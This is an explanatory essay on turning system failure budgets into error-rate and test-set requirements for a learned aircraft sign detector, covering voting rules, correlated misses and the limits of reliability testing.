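# From the properties of a learned model to the safety and security requirements of a system

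## Systems, learned components and requirements

A system requirement is a condition on the behaviour of a whole system in its setting, such as a limit on how often an aircraft's warning system may fail to warn. A learned model is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to data; a trained neural network is the usual example. Engineers now build learned models into cars, aircraft, medical devices and software agents. Safety and security engineers describe their work in terms of accidents, attacks and how likely they are, while machine-learning engineers talk about architectures, training data and test scores. So far, engineers can only partly explain how the choice of an architecture or a dataset affects the chance of an accident or a security breach.

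### A sign detector on an aircraft

An example from aviation makes the terms concrete. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses an emergency braking system that watches for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A forward-facing camera sends video to a pre-processing step, which turns it into a sequence of images. A deep neural network examines each image and reports whether it contains a No Entry sign. A post-processing step collects twelve of these reports and confirms a sign if enough of them are positive. The braking controller then raises an alert in the cockpit. (The full system can also brake by itself, a function that Pai leaves aside.)

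The neural network is the learned model. The learned component consists of the network, its pre-processing and post-processing, and the hardware they run on. The system is everything from the camera to the cockpit alert, and for some questions it also includes the crew. Design choices are what the developers decide before or during training: the architecture of the network, the learning method, and the images they collect and label. A model property can be measured on the network alone, such as the share of signs it misses in a set of test images. The model and the component can score quite differently. The network may miss the sign in a fair number of single images while the component rarely misses a sign, because the component uses twelve images.

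A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The alert has two hazards. It can stay silent as the aircraft nears a restricted area, or it can sound when no such area is near. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and nobody can determine it from the network alone. For example, a missed sign hurts no one if the pilot has seen it. In Pai's account, the pilot's own lookout is the main safeguard, and the alert is an extra layer for a distracted crew.

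### How engineers set safety requirements

Conventional safety engineering starts with the accident and works back to the parts. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report on learned models in physical systems, considers a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. The same aircraft may therefore face different limits in airline and military service.

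Engineers work in a settled order, first listing the hazards and estimating how likely and severe the resulting harms are. They then choose safeguards, write the requirements and build the system. Next, they verify the system (check it against its requirements) and validate it (check that it suits its purpose). Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use.

Severity decides how strict a requirement has to be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, a 1988 circular from the US aviation regulator, since revised, calls for failure conditions to be less probable the more severe they are. A failure budget is the highest probability of a harmful event that engineers allow a system or one of its parts. (Aviation papers call it a quantitative safety objective.) According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the budget in European rules for vertical take-off aircraft ranges from $10^{-9}$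 for a catastrophic failure in the "Enhanced" category to $10^{-3}$ for a minor failure. A malfunction of the sign alert counts as minor, so its budget is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

Engineers then divide the budget among the components, a step called allocation. They commonly use a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. If any one of several parts can cause the hazard alone, their failure probabilities roughly add up, so the parts must share the budget. Each part can have a looser limit when the hazard requires two independent parts to fail, because their probabilities then multiply. The sign alert has no backup, so a malfunction of the learned component, the controller or the cockpit warning system is enough to make it fail. Each therefore gets a tighter budget than it would in a design with redundancy. The learned component's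 share is two missed signs in ten thousand taxi operations.

### Why learned models fit neither hardware nor software practice

Failure-rate budgets were developed for hardware. Engineers have records of how often relays and sensors wear out or break, and they use a fault tree to calculate the system's failure rate from the component rates. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of design errors, and a design error shows every time the triggering input arrives. According to Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools for avionics, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. An article from the Safety-Critical Systems Club describes mechanical engineers who ask for the reliability of a piece of software and are unhappy to hear that it is either one or zero.

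Aviation software must therefore be developed to a set level of rigour instead of meeting a failure budget. Errors in conventional software do not appear in the fault tree. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the standards usually specify the assurance processes, the intermediate documents such as requirements and test plans, and the reviews, tests and analyses. These are meant to find and remove design errors. The more severe the hazard, the lower the failure budget for the hardware and the higher the level of rigour for the software.

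Once training has stopped, a learned model, like software, gives the same output for the same input every time, so its errors are systematic. But rigour helps when reviewers can compare a program with a specification of what it should do, and a network has no such specification for its inner workings. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) add that safety engineers can treat critical software as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this holds for any learned model in a real application, because testers find failures too easily.

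If the errors will not go away, the alternative is to count them, as with hardware. Pai justifies this by looking at the inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for image $x$, and let $\Pr(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ turns up in use. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x)\ \text{is wrong}] \cdot \Pr(x)$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 for an image on which the network errs and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong. It is the generalisation error, the expected error on new inputs from a stated distribution, when every error counts the same. All the randomness in it comes from the world outside the network.

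The resulting failure rate depends on both the network and the conditions in which it is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 1 percent of signs in clear weather and 20 percent in fog. The same detector would miss about 1.4 percent of signs at an airport with fog 2 percent of the time and 6.7 percent at one with fog 30 percent of the time. A requirement on the failure rate therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use.

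The National Academies compare the best accuracy on ImageNet, a public benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of $10^{-9}$, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They give the best accuracy as 97.0 percent, citing a 2019 paper, and conclude that existing learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap. This seems right for a component whose every error could kill, and a somewhat better benchmark score would not change that. The comparison is loose as a general yardstick, because an ImageNet score counts errors per image, whereas aviation limits are set on failures per flight hour, and $10^{-9}$ is the limit for catastrophic failures. Pai calculates that the sign detector can miss about one image in ten and still stay within its allowed failure rate, provided that misses on successive images are independent.

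### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm that arises without an attacker, such as when fog hides a sign or the sign appears at an angle missing from the training images. Security concerns harm or breaches that an attacker causes. A breach need not hurt anyone. For example, a thief who copies the detector's parameters from a maintenance computer breaches the system's security but doesn't make any flight less safe.

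Sources differ on whether safety includes security. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which reports the results of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, counts resilience against adversaries as a type of safety, alongside safety in terms of the system's states (a drone never hits the ceiling) and safety as the people around the system experience it. The National Academies confine safety to physical harm to people, property and the environment, and place security among the broader concerns outside their scope. Yet they also name adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an image cause large mistakes, as one reason why learned models fit poorly with established practice, and they want verification teams to test every learned component against such attacks. It is hard to see how they could leave these attacks out, since an attacker who hides a runway sign from the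 detector causes the accident that the safety engineer is trying to prevent.

Safety and security still place different requirements on a component. Under a safety requirement, each error counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose the detector fails on one pattern of dirt that appears on one sign in ten million. This failure is negligible against an allowed miss rate of two in ten thousand. But an attacker who learns of the pattern can paint it on a sign, and the detector will then miss that sign on every pass. Security requirements therefore start from a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They specify that no attacker within those limits should succeed, or at least that success should take more resources than it is worth. They also cover matters that a miss rate does not measure, such as who can alter the training images or the stored network.

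Pai's derivation assumes that the data arrive uncorrupted from the camera and that pre-processing introduces no adversarial changes. His figures are for safety, so a detector that met all of them could still be easy to attack.

### From design choices to models, and from models to systems

To justify a design choice by its effect on safety, an engineer needs to know how the choice affects the model's properties and how those properties affect system outcomes. For example, the engineer needs to know how a deeper network, or ten thousand more images of signs at dusk, changes the miss rate, and how the miss rate affects the number of taxiing aircraft that enter a restricted area.

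For the link from design choices to the model, Bensalem and colleagues offer a way of dividing up the generalisation error:

- The estimation error is the gap between this network and the best network with the same architecture. They associate it with training.
- The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier of any design. They associate it with the choice of architecture.
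- The Bayes error is what remains even for the best possible classifier. It arises, for instance, when a sign is so blurred that two people label the image differently, and better data collection can reduce it.

The three parts add up exactly to the total, but they are hard to quantify because nobody can search all possible parameter settings for the best network of a given architecture. Their causes are also hard to separate cleanly. The estimation error depends on the data as well as on the training, because the same learning method tends to get closer to the best network when it has more training images.

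A learned model affects the system through everything around the network, such as the post-processing, the other sensors and the crew. Engineers can work from the system down to the model or from the model up to the system. Pai works downward, starting from the budget for the hazard, allocating a share to the learned component and deriving the miss rate that the network must not exceed. He contrasts this with methods that work upward, from test data and a trained model to an estimate of how reliable that model is. Working downward gives engineers a target before any model exists, but no assurance that a model can reach it. The reliability measured by working upward may be excellent or useless, depending on the hazard budget, which has to come from outside the measurement.

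Bensalem and colleagues arrange a system in five levels and ask both how measures at the higher levels break down into measures at the lower ones and how guarantees at the lower levels combine into guarantees at the higher ones. They think existing methods do not yet deliver provable guarantees, and they leave part of their own approach to combining guarantees for future work.

In practice, designers have to reconcile what the system requires of a learned component with what the component can do, and they may change either. The National Academies describe the component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of mitigating errors elsewhere in the design. A team whose detector misses too many signs can gather more images or change the network. It can also keep the model as it is and change what the system requires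 of it, by adding a second sensor or by narrowing the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work) to daylight and clear weather.

### Training data as specification

The National Academies, describing knowledge and practice at the end of 2024, trace much of the difficulty to the way developers specify a learned component. In a conventional design, each component has a written functional specification. A learned component is specified by a set of training examples instead, and "this specification will always be incomplete", because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Developers have to assume smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an output between theirs. For example, a network that recognises a sign at 40 metres and at 60 should also recognise it at 50. This assumption can fail badly,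 as it does with adversarial images, which the network misclassifies even though they are very close to images it classifies correctly.

Developers do, however, write requirements for learned components, and Pai lists ten for the sign detector. Bensalem and colleagues regard an error rate for object detection as fairly straightforward to specify, unlike control tasks, where engineers must translate the safety requirement into reward signals for the learning algorithm. But no one can write down the rule for which arrangements of pixels are a No Entry sign, so a reviewer can count the network's errors but cannot check its logic line by line. The National Academies would have designers specify the amount of training data and the dimensions along which it must vary. For the sign detector, those dimensions might be distance, lighting, weather and the wear of the paint.

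Explaining an error after it occurs is no easier. The National Academies observe that a model's performance may come from its architecture, its training method, or peculiarities of the training or real-world data, and that the model's opacity often makes it hard to tell which. If the detector misses signs at dusk, the training set may hold too few dusk images, the network may discard faint edges in its early layers, or the training objective may have penalised misses too lightly. All three would produce the same test score, but each needs a different repair. Safety engineers are expected to trace a failure to its cause, so this uncertainty matters more in a safety-critical system than in a consumer product.

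Another gap is that research has concentrated on evaluating the quality of the learning algorithm and the model it produces, rather than the integrated system in the environment where people use it. The National Academies call the first learner-centric evaluation and the second application-centric evaluation. They find little guidance on application-centric evaluation in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice once a component leaves development for integration and use.

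For the sign detector, a learner-centric test measures the share of signs the network finds in held-out images. An application-centric test checks whether the aircraft stops in time. By Pai's figures, detection has to begin 85 metres from the sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 of those metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and needs roughly 20 more to brake. If the crew took five seconds to react, the aircraft would overrun the sign, even with the same network and the same score on the held-out images.

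## From a system failure budget to a model's error rate

Pai turns the failure budget for the sign alert into a limit on how often the neural network may miss a sign in a single image. Most of the steps are simple arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that misses on successive images are independent, and Pai says they are not.

### The sign detector's share of the budget

Pai derives the learned component's share of the alert's budget of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour from an earlier assessment of the same system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The fault tree in that assessment leaves $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight for signs that the component misses. The analysis then halves this figure to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes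 two No Entry signs. The halving makes sense if the aircraft passes one sign per taxi operation, because two failure probabilities of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ add up to $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight.

Pai keeps these numbers but changes part of the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai points out that the alert can also fail to sound while the braking system and the cockpit warning system are both running. This correction matters for a learned component because a network can overlook a sign without breaking down.

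### From twelve images to a miss rate

Post-processing confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images contain a detection. It therefore fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. Let $p$ be the probability of a miss in one image and $M$ the number of misses among the twelve. If every image has the same miss probability and the misses are independent, $M$ follows a binomial distribution, and

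$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \Pr(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly $i$ misses. For $i = 7$, there are 792 ways to choose which seven images the network misses, and each has probability $p^7(1-p)^5$. With $p = 0.1$, this term is $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, and the other five terms raise the total only to $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

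Pai plots the formula for a range of miss rates and thresholds. With a threshold of six detections, the probability of not confirming a sign reaches the budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at a miss rate of about 0.124. He sets the requirement lower, at a miss rate of 0.1, where the probability is only a quarter of the budget.

The voting rule lets the network miss one image in ten even though the failure budget is only two in ten thousand. At a miss rate of 0.1, the network misses 1.2 of the twelve images on average, so seven misses are very unlikely. The limit depends on the voting threshold. By the same formula, the network could miss about 17 percent of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8 percent if the component needed seven.

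Pai also requires that the share of misses in a set of twelve images not exceed 0.187. He gets this limit by adding one standard deviation to the mean number of misses and dividing by twelve. The limit is hard to reconcile with the other requirements. Three misses out of twelve exceed it, and a network that followed the binomial model exactly, with a miss rate of 0.1, would produce three or more misses on about 11 percent of approaches, though post-processing would still confirm the sign on nearly all of those approaches.

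### Generalisation error and the size of the test set

Pai then connects the miss rate to the generalisation error, which machine-learning engineers already estimate. When every image contains a sign, the only possible error is a miss, so the generalisation error equals the miss rate and has the same limit of 0.124.

Developers cannot calculate this error exactly because they do not know the true distribution of images. They estimate it from a test set, in which Pai requires the network to miss at most 10 percent of the signs. Its false negative rate must therefore be at most 0.1 or, equivalently, its recall must be at least 0.9.

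The restriction to images that contain a sign is essential. Suppose only 1 percent of images in use contain one. A network that never reported a sign would miss every sign, but its generalisation error over all images would be 0.01, far below the limit.

The test set must also be large enough for the measured rate to lie close to the true one. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over independent samples strays far from its expected value:

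$$\Pr(|R - \hat{R}| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2\eta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $R$ is the generalisation error, $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on $\eta$ test images, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between the two. If the right-hand side is to be no more than some small probability $\delta$, the number of images must satisfy

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai chooses $\delta = 10^{-3}$ and sets the tolerance to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require a test set of 26,393 independent images. With that many images, the measured miss rate would be off by more than 0.012 at most once in a thousand such tests. A network that missed 10 percent of the test images would therefore very probably have a true miss rate below 0.112. Pai picks $\delta$ to match the order of magnitude of the safety budget, although the budget limits failures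 in operation and $\delta$ limits the chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than the tolerance.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any data distribution, and Pai notes that this makes the sample size pessimistic. He suggests a normal approximation as one alternative. At a miss rate of 0.1, that approximation reduces the sample size to about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and $\delta$.

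Both calculations require independent samples. Images from one approach to a sign resemble each other, so 26,393 images from 2,200 approaches would contain less information than the formula assumes. Engineers could instead take one image from each of 26,393 approaches. This would give them a sound estimate of the miss rate, but they could not use it to determine whether misses tend to occur together within the same approach.

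### When misses occur together

The braking distances make independence implausible. The pilot's reaction and the braking take up about 66 of the 85 metres available, leaving about 19 metres for detection, or 1.2 seconds at 30 knots. If the twelve images fill this interval, they are about a tenth of a second apart, and the aircraft moves 1.6 metres from one to the next. Glare or faded paint that makes the network miss the sign in one image will usually still be there in the next. Pai describes the images as a correlated time series and concludes that the network's answers are not independent either.

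He does maintain that the images are identically distributed, which is debatable, since the sign grows larger in the picture as the aircraft approaches. But this matters little, because if the misses were independent and their rates varied around an average of 0.1 across images, seven or more misses would be slightly less likely than the binomial formula predicts.

Research on cars supports the expectation that misses persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that whether a learned detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. As a result, they say, detections close together in time are highly correlated. In one example, a detector using lidar (laser ranging) loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and black. If a tracking program treats the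 misses as independent, each with a probability of 0.05, its estimate of the probability that the car exists falls to 0.11. With a model of persistent misses, the estimate stays at 0.875. Such a model improved tracking for all three detectors Motro and Ghosh tested.

The problem also predates learned components. In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) observed that successive software failures can easily depend on one another and that much of the software reliability literature did not seriously address this.

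Pai does not calculate how much correlation would change his result. A beta-binomial model gives an idea. In this model the miss probability varies from one approach to the next, following a beta distribution with mean $p$. The more it varies, the higher the correlation $\rho$ between misses on any two images of the same approach. The probability of exactly $k$ misses is

$$\Pr(M = k) = \binom{12}{k} \frac{B(k+\alpha,\; 12-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \quad \beta = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

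where $B$ is the beta function. With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, for instance, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 8.1. The figures in the following table are fresh calculations and do not come from Pai. They all assume a miss rate of 0.1 and his threshold of six detections.

| Correlation between misses | Probability of not confirming a sign | Multiple of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independence) | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.25 |
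| 0.011 | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| 0.05 | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 11 |
| 0.1 | $8.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 41 |
| 0.3 | $4.4 \times 10^{-2}$ | 220 |
| 1 (complete dependence) | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of about 0.011 is enough to use up the whole budget. Pai does not estimate the correlation for this detector, but misses on images a tenth of a second apart are likely to be at least that correlated.

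The beta distribution is a convenient choice, and another distribution would give somewhat different numbers, but a cruder model leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sun is low behind the sign on 1 percent of approaches, and that the network misses 70 percent of images on those approaches and 9.4 percent on all others. Its overall miss rate is still 0.1. Even if misses are independent within each approach, the component fails to confirm about 0.9 percent of signs, which is 44 times the budget. Almost all of these failures occur in low sun.

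Some patterns of misses cause more failures than complete dependence does. A detector that missed exactly seven images on 17 percent of approaches and none on the rest would also have a miss rate of 0.1, and it would fail on all of that 17 percent. This is the worst case for that miss rate, because the average number of misses per approach is 1.2 and every failure takes at least seven. To guarantee that the system meets its budget under any pattern of misses, the per-image limit would have to be about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, more than 800 times stricter than the limit Pai sets.

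The error from assuming that misses are independent grows with the number of misses needed to cause a failure. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of missing all fourteen images in a given run would be $10^{-14}$ if misses were independent and 0.1 if they were completely dependent. The true value could lie almost anywhere in between.

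Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) avoid the assumption in a simplified braking example in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. Their car hits a stationary object only if every distance estimate within a buffer zone is too long. Since they know little about how the errors depend on each other, they bound the probability of a collision by the lowest miss probability of any single frame. If the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km and misses it in the last frame with a probability below 0.001, it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. The bound is safe, but it requires a low miss probability in a single frame because it doesn't count the chances to detect the object in the other frames.

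Vaicenavicius and colleagues call independence the most optimistic assumption when errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. They use it only to show that a system is unsafe, since a system that fails to meet its target with independent errors will also fail with correlated ones. By this reasoning, a miss rate above the 0.124 from Pai's formula is enough to reject a network, but a lower rate is not enough to accept one.

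### Whether the per-image limit secures the budget

Pai nevertheless defends his requirements by arguing that random failure lies between the best and worst behaviour the component can show. The network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images, and the post-processing follows a fixed rule. At best, the component is right every time, and at worst, the network consistently misses the sign and the post-processing consistently rejects it. Pai derived the requirements from a model of random failure, so they meet the budget by construction. He concludes that any systematic behaviour verified against them will also meet the budget, and that the requirements represent the "tolerable worst-case".

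The description of the extremes is right, but the conclusion does not follow for the per-image limit. A network whose misses are correlated also falls between perfect and worst behaviour, and it can exceed the failure budget at the same miss rate. For example, a network that misses every image on one approach in ten meets the limit of 0.1 but fails 500 times as often as the budget allows. The requirements guarantee that the budget is met only if misses are independent. A network can also be safe without meeting the per-image limit. One that missed exactly six images on every approach would have a miss rate of 0.5 but would never leave a sign unconfirmed.

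Pai also argues that he uses the binomial model to specify requirements, not to verify them. To verify the component, engineers must use data that is correlated as it is in operation, and check the component against all ten requirements. One of the ten is the component-level requirement itself, that the average probability of not detecting a sign must be below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

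This argument is much better, and it justifies the method as a whole. A component that demonstrably satisfies the component-level requirement stays within its budget, however its misses cluster. But the argument depends entirely on that requirement, so engineers have to verify it directly, on complete approaches instead of single images. The per-image limit is still useful as a design target that developers can work towards before they have recorded thousands of approaches. With it, they can see early on that a network that misses 20 percent of images is not good enough for this voting rule.

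Engineers could also try to describe how misses cluster and derive a better per-image limit from that. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, addresses the same mismatch between levels. A hazard depends on a sequence of errors, but the perception component works on one frame at a time. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can produce a wrong speed estimate and then a dangerous left turn. The paper proposes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of the hazardous sequence using the probabilities of particular error patterns in the frames. The formula may differ between driving conditions.

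The binomial formula is in effect a linking expression that assumes independence. For the sign detector, engineers could replace it with one fitted to recorded approaches, with separate miss rates for fog, darkness and low sun. They would need a lot of data to do this well, because they would have to distinguish a correlation of about 0.01, which keeps the component just inside its budget, from one of about 0.05, which puts it over by a factor of eleven.

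### Earlier derivations

Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a more lenient limit for the same system. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and confirmed a sign after five detections. They used a Poisson distribution, which usually models counts of rare events, but acknowledged that a binomial distribution is more precise. Pai considers their justification weak.

The binomial formula bears him out on the numbers. With a threshold of five, the component fails when the network misses eight or more images. At a miss rate of 0.19 and with independent misses, this happens with a probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$, which is twice the effective budget. (It coincides with the allowance of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight before the halving, perhaps by chance.)

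The choice between a Poisson and a binomial distribution seems to matter much less than correlation between misses. With independent misses, the limits of Dmitriev and colleagues give a failure probability eight times as high as Pai's. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, theirs give $1.6 \times 10^{-2}$ and his give $8.1 \times 10^{-3}$, a factor of two. The same correlation raises the failure probability under Pai's own limits by a factor of about 160.

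Pai writes that, as far as he knows, his paper is the first to relate system safety systematically to the safety-related performance of learned models. His method goes further than that of Dmitriev and colleagues by also covering generalisation error and the size of the test set. But research on cars had already used the basic idea of deriving an error rate from a system target.

One is the braking example of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, and another is *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures. The model derives the permitted rate of perception errors from a target failure rate for the vehicle. For each range of speeds, it multiplies the probability of driving in that range by the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation, then adds up the results. A perception error on an empty road does not count as a vehicle failure, so the permitted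 error rate can be higher than the vehicle's target failure rate.

### False alarms, robustness and changing conditions

In Pai's fault tree, the budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ covers both ways the learned component can malfunction, which are missing a sign that is there and confirming one that is not. He then confines the analysis to operations in which a sign is present, allocates the entire budget to misses, and assumes that the camera never sees anything that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. He acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic, and he suggests including them with a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

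A lower threshold makes false alarms more likely, so they would also affect the choice of threshold. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the network wrongly reports a sign in 10 percent of images that contain none, and that these errors are independent. With a threshold of six, post-processing would confirm a non-existent sign in $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ of sequences of twelve images. With a threshold of five, it would do so eight times as often.

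An aircraft also spends far more time without a sign in view than with one. At ten images a second, five minutes of taxiing contain about 250 separate sequences. With a false positive rate of 0.1, equal to the permitted miss rate, about one such taxi in eight would bring a false alert even with the threshold of six, so that rate would be much too high. False alarms are also a safety risk in a system that brakes by itself. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that unnecessary braking can injure passengers or cause a collision with a vehicle behind.

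The derivation also omits robustness to altered or abnormal images, which Pai proposes to treat in future work as a separate portion of the generalisation error.

Finally, the derivation assumes that the miss rate stays constant. Pai recognises that it may change if the images encountered in use drift from those in the test set, for example when an airport installs new lighting or a camera lens ages. He recommends carefully describing the operational design domain and considering how long the distribution of inputs can be expected to remain stable. Drift matters more under the voting rule because a failure takes seven misses, so the probability of failure rises steeply with the miss rate. If the miss rate rose from 0.1 to 0.15, the failure probability would increase about thirteenfold even with independent misses, from $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$, which is more than three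 times the budget.

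## Whether the required error rate can be demonstrated

Pai's component-level requirement allows two unconfirmed signs in ten thousand taxi operations. Engineers have to run the finished component and count its failures to show that it meets this limit. Testing can support a limit of two in ten thousand, but not the limit of one in a billion that applies to catastrophic failures.

### Reliability under an operational profile

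Engineers express reliability as the probability of failure on one demand or in one hour. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as an approach to a No Entry sign. Both figures hold only for a particular operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues note that, if every error counts the same, a model's generalisation error under the operational profile equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic systems.

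Suppose, with invented figures, that the sign component fails to confirm one sign in 10,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. A passenger fleet does 5 percent of its taxiing at night, and a cargo fleet does 60 percent. With the same component, their failure probabilities per taxi operation are

$$\text{passenger: } 0.95 \times 10^{-4} + 0.05 \times 10^{-3} = 1.45 \times 10^{-4}$$

$$\text{cargo: } 0.40 \times 10^{-4} + 0.60 \times 10^{-3} = 6.4 \times 10^{-4}$$

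The component stays within its budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ in the passenger fleet and exceeds it more than threefold in the cargo fleet. It would exactly meet the budget in a fleet that did 11 percent of its taxiing at night.

### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95 percent confidence choose $n$ so that a component this bad would pass at most one time in twenty:

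$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

For the sign component, $p = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ and the rule requires about 15,000 taxi operations with no unconfirmed signs, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. Twenty aircraft making four flights a day would complete them in about three months.

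A component that meets the requirement can still fail this test. One that fails at a quarter of the permitted rate has about a 53 percent chance of at least one failure in 15,000 operations. The sign component would have this rate under Pai's per-image limit if misses were independent. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a component would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the permitted rate. Testers can allow some failures if they set the number in advance, but the test then needs about 23,700 operations to allow one failure and 31,500 to allow two.

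Each trial here is a whole approach, so the clustering of misses within an approach no longer matters, but similarity between approaches does. A fleet that flies between five airports passes the same few dozen signs repeatedly, and engineers would learn little about a new sign from 15,000 approaches to 40 old ones.

### Budgets beyond the reach of testing

For a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the same rule requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours.

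Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, made this argument about conventional software in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to occur.

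They found an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same mission requirement falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 1.3 years at one input a day. This helps a little with the sign detector, because a computer can process a recorded approach faster than a taxiing aircraft can make one, but somebody still has to record the approaches. Developers can also simulate them, though Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photorealistic image is not necessarily like a real one.

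In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. To demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, developers would have to drive the cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They estimated that this would take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

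The 3/p rule reproduces the lower end of this range. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article about the report, gives the human benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no worse than human drivers. The benchmark for reported injuries is 77 per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million miles without one would support the equivalent claim. Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers takes many more miles, because testers have to tell two similar rates apart.

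Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club article *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

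### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a component before its final test, for example from simulations or similar products. They can express this knowledge as a prior probability distribution over the failure rate and use Bayesian inference to combine it with the test results. But an assessor can obtain a favourable answer by choosing a convenient prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as a probability $\theta$ that the component never fails, and then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it. In this case, that distribution places the remaining probability, $1-\theta$, just above the permitted failure rate $b$, where failures are hardest to detect. After $n$ trials without a failure, the probability that the component meets its limit is then at least

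$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For the sign component, an assessor who starts with $\theta = 0.9$ reaches 95 percent confidence after about 3,700 operations, a quarter of the number under the 3/p rule. With $\theta = 0.5$, the assessor needs 14,700 operations, almost as many as under the rule. With $\theta = 0.1$, the number rises to 25,700.

At $10^{-9}$ per hour, even the assessor who starts at 0.9 needs 750 million hours without a failure. A more realistic 100,000 hours raises the probability only from 0.9 to 0.900009. The result is almost entirely the assessor's prior belief, so the test gives anyone who doubted that belief almost no reason to accept it.

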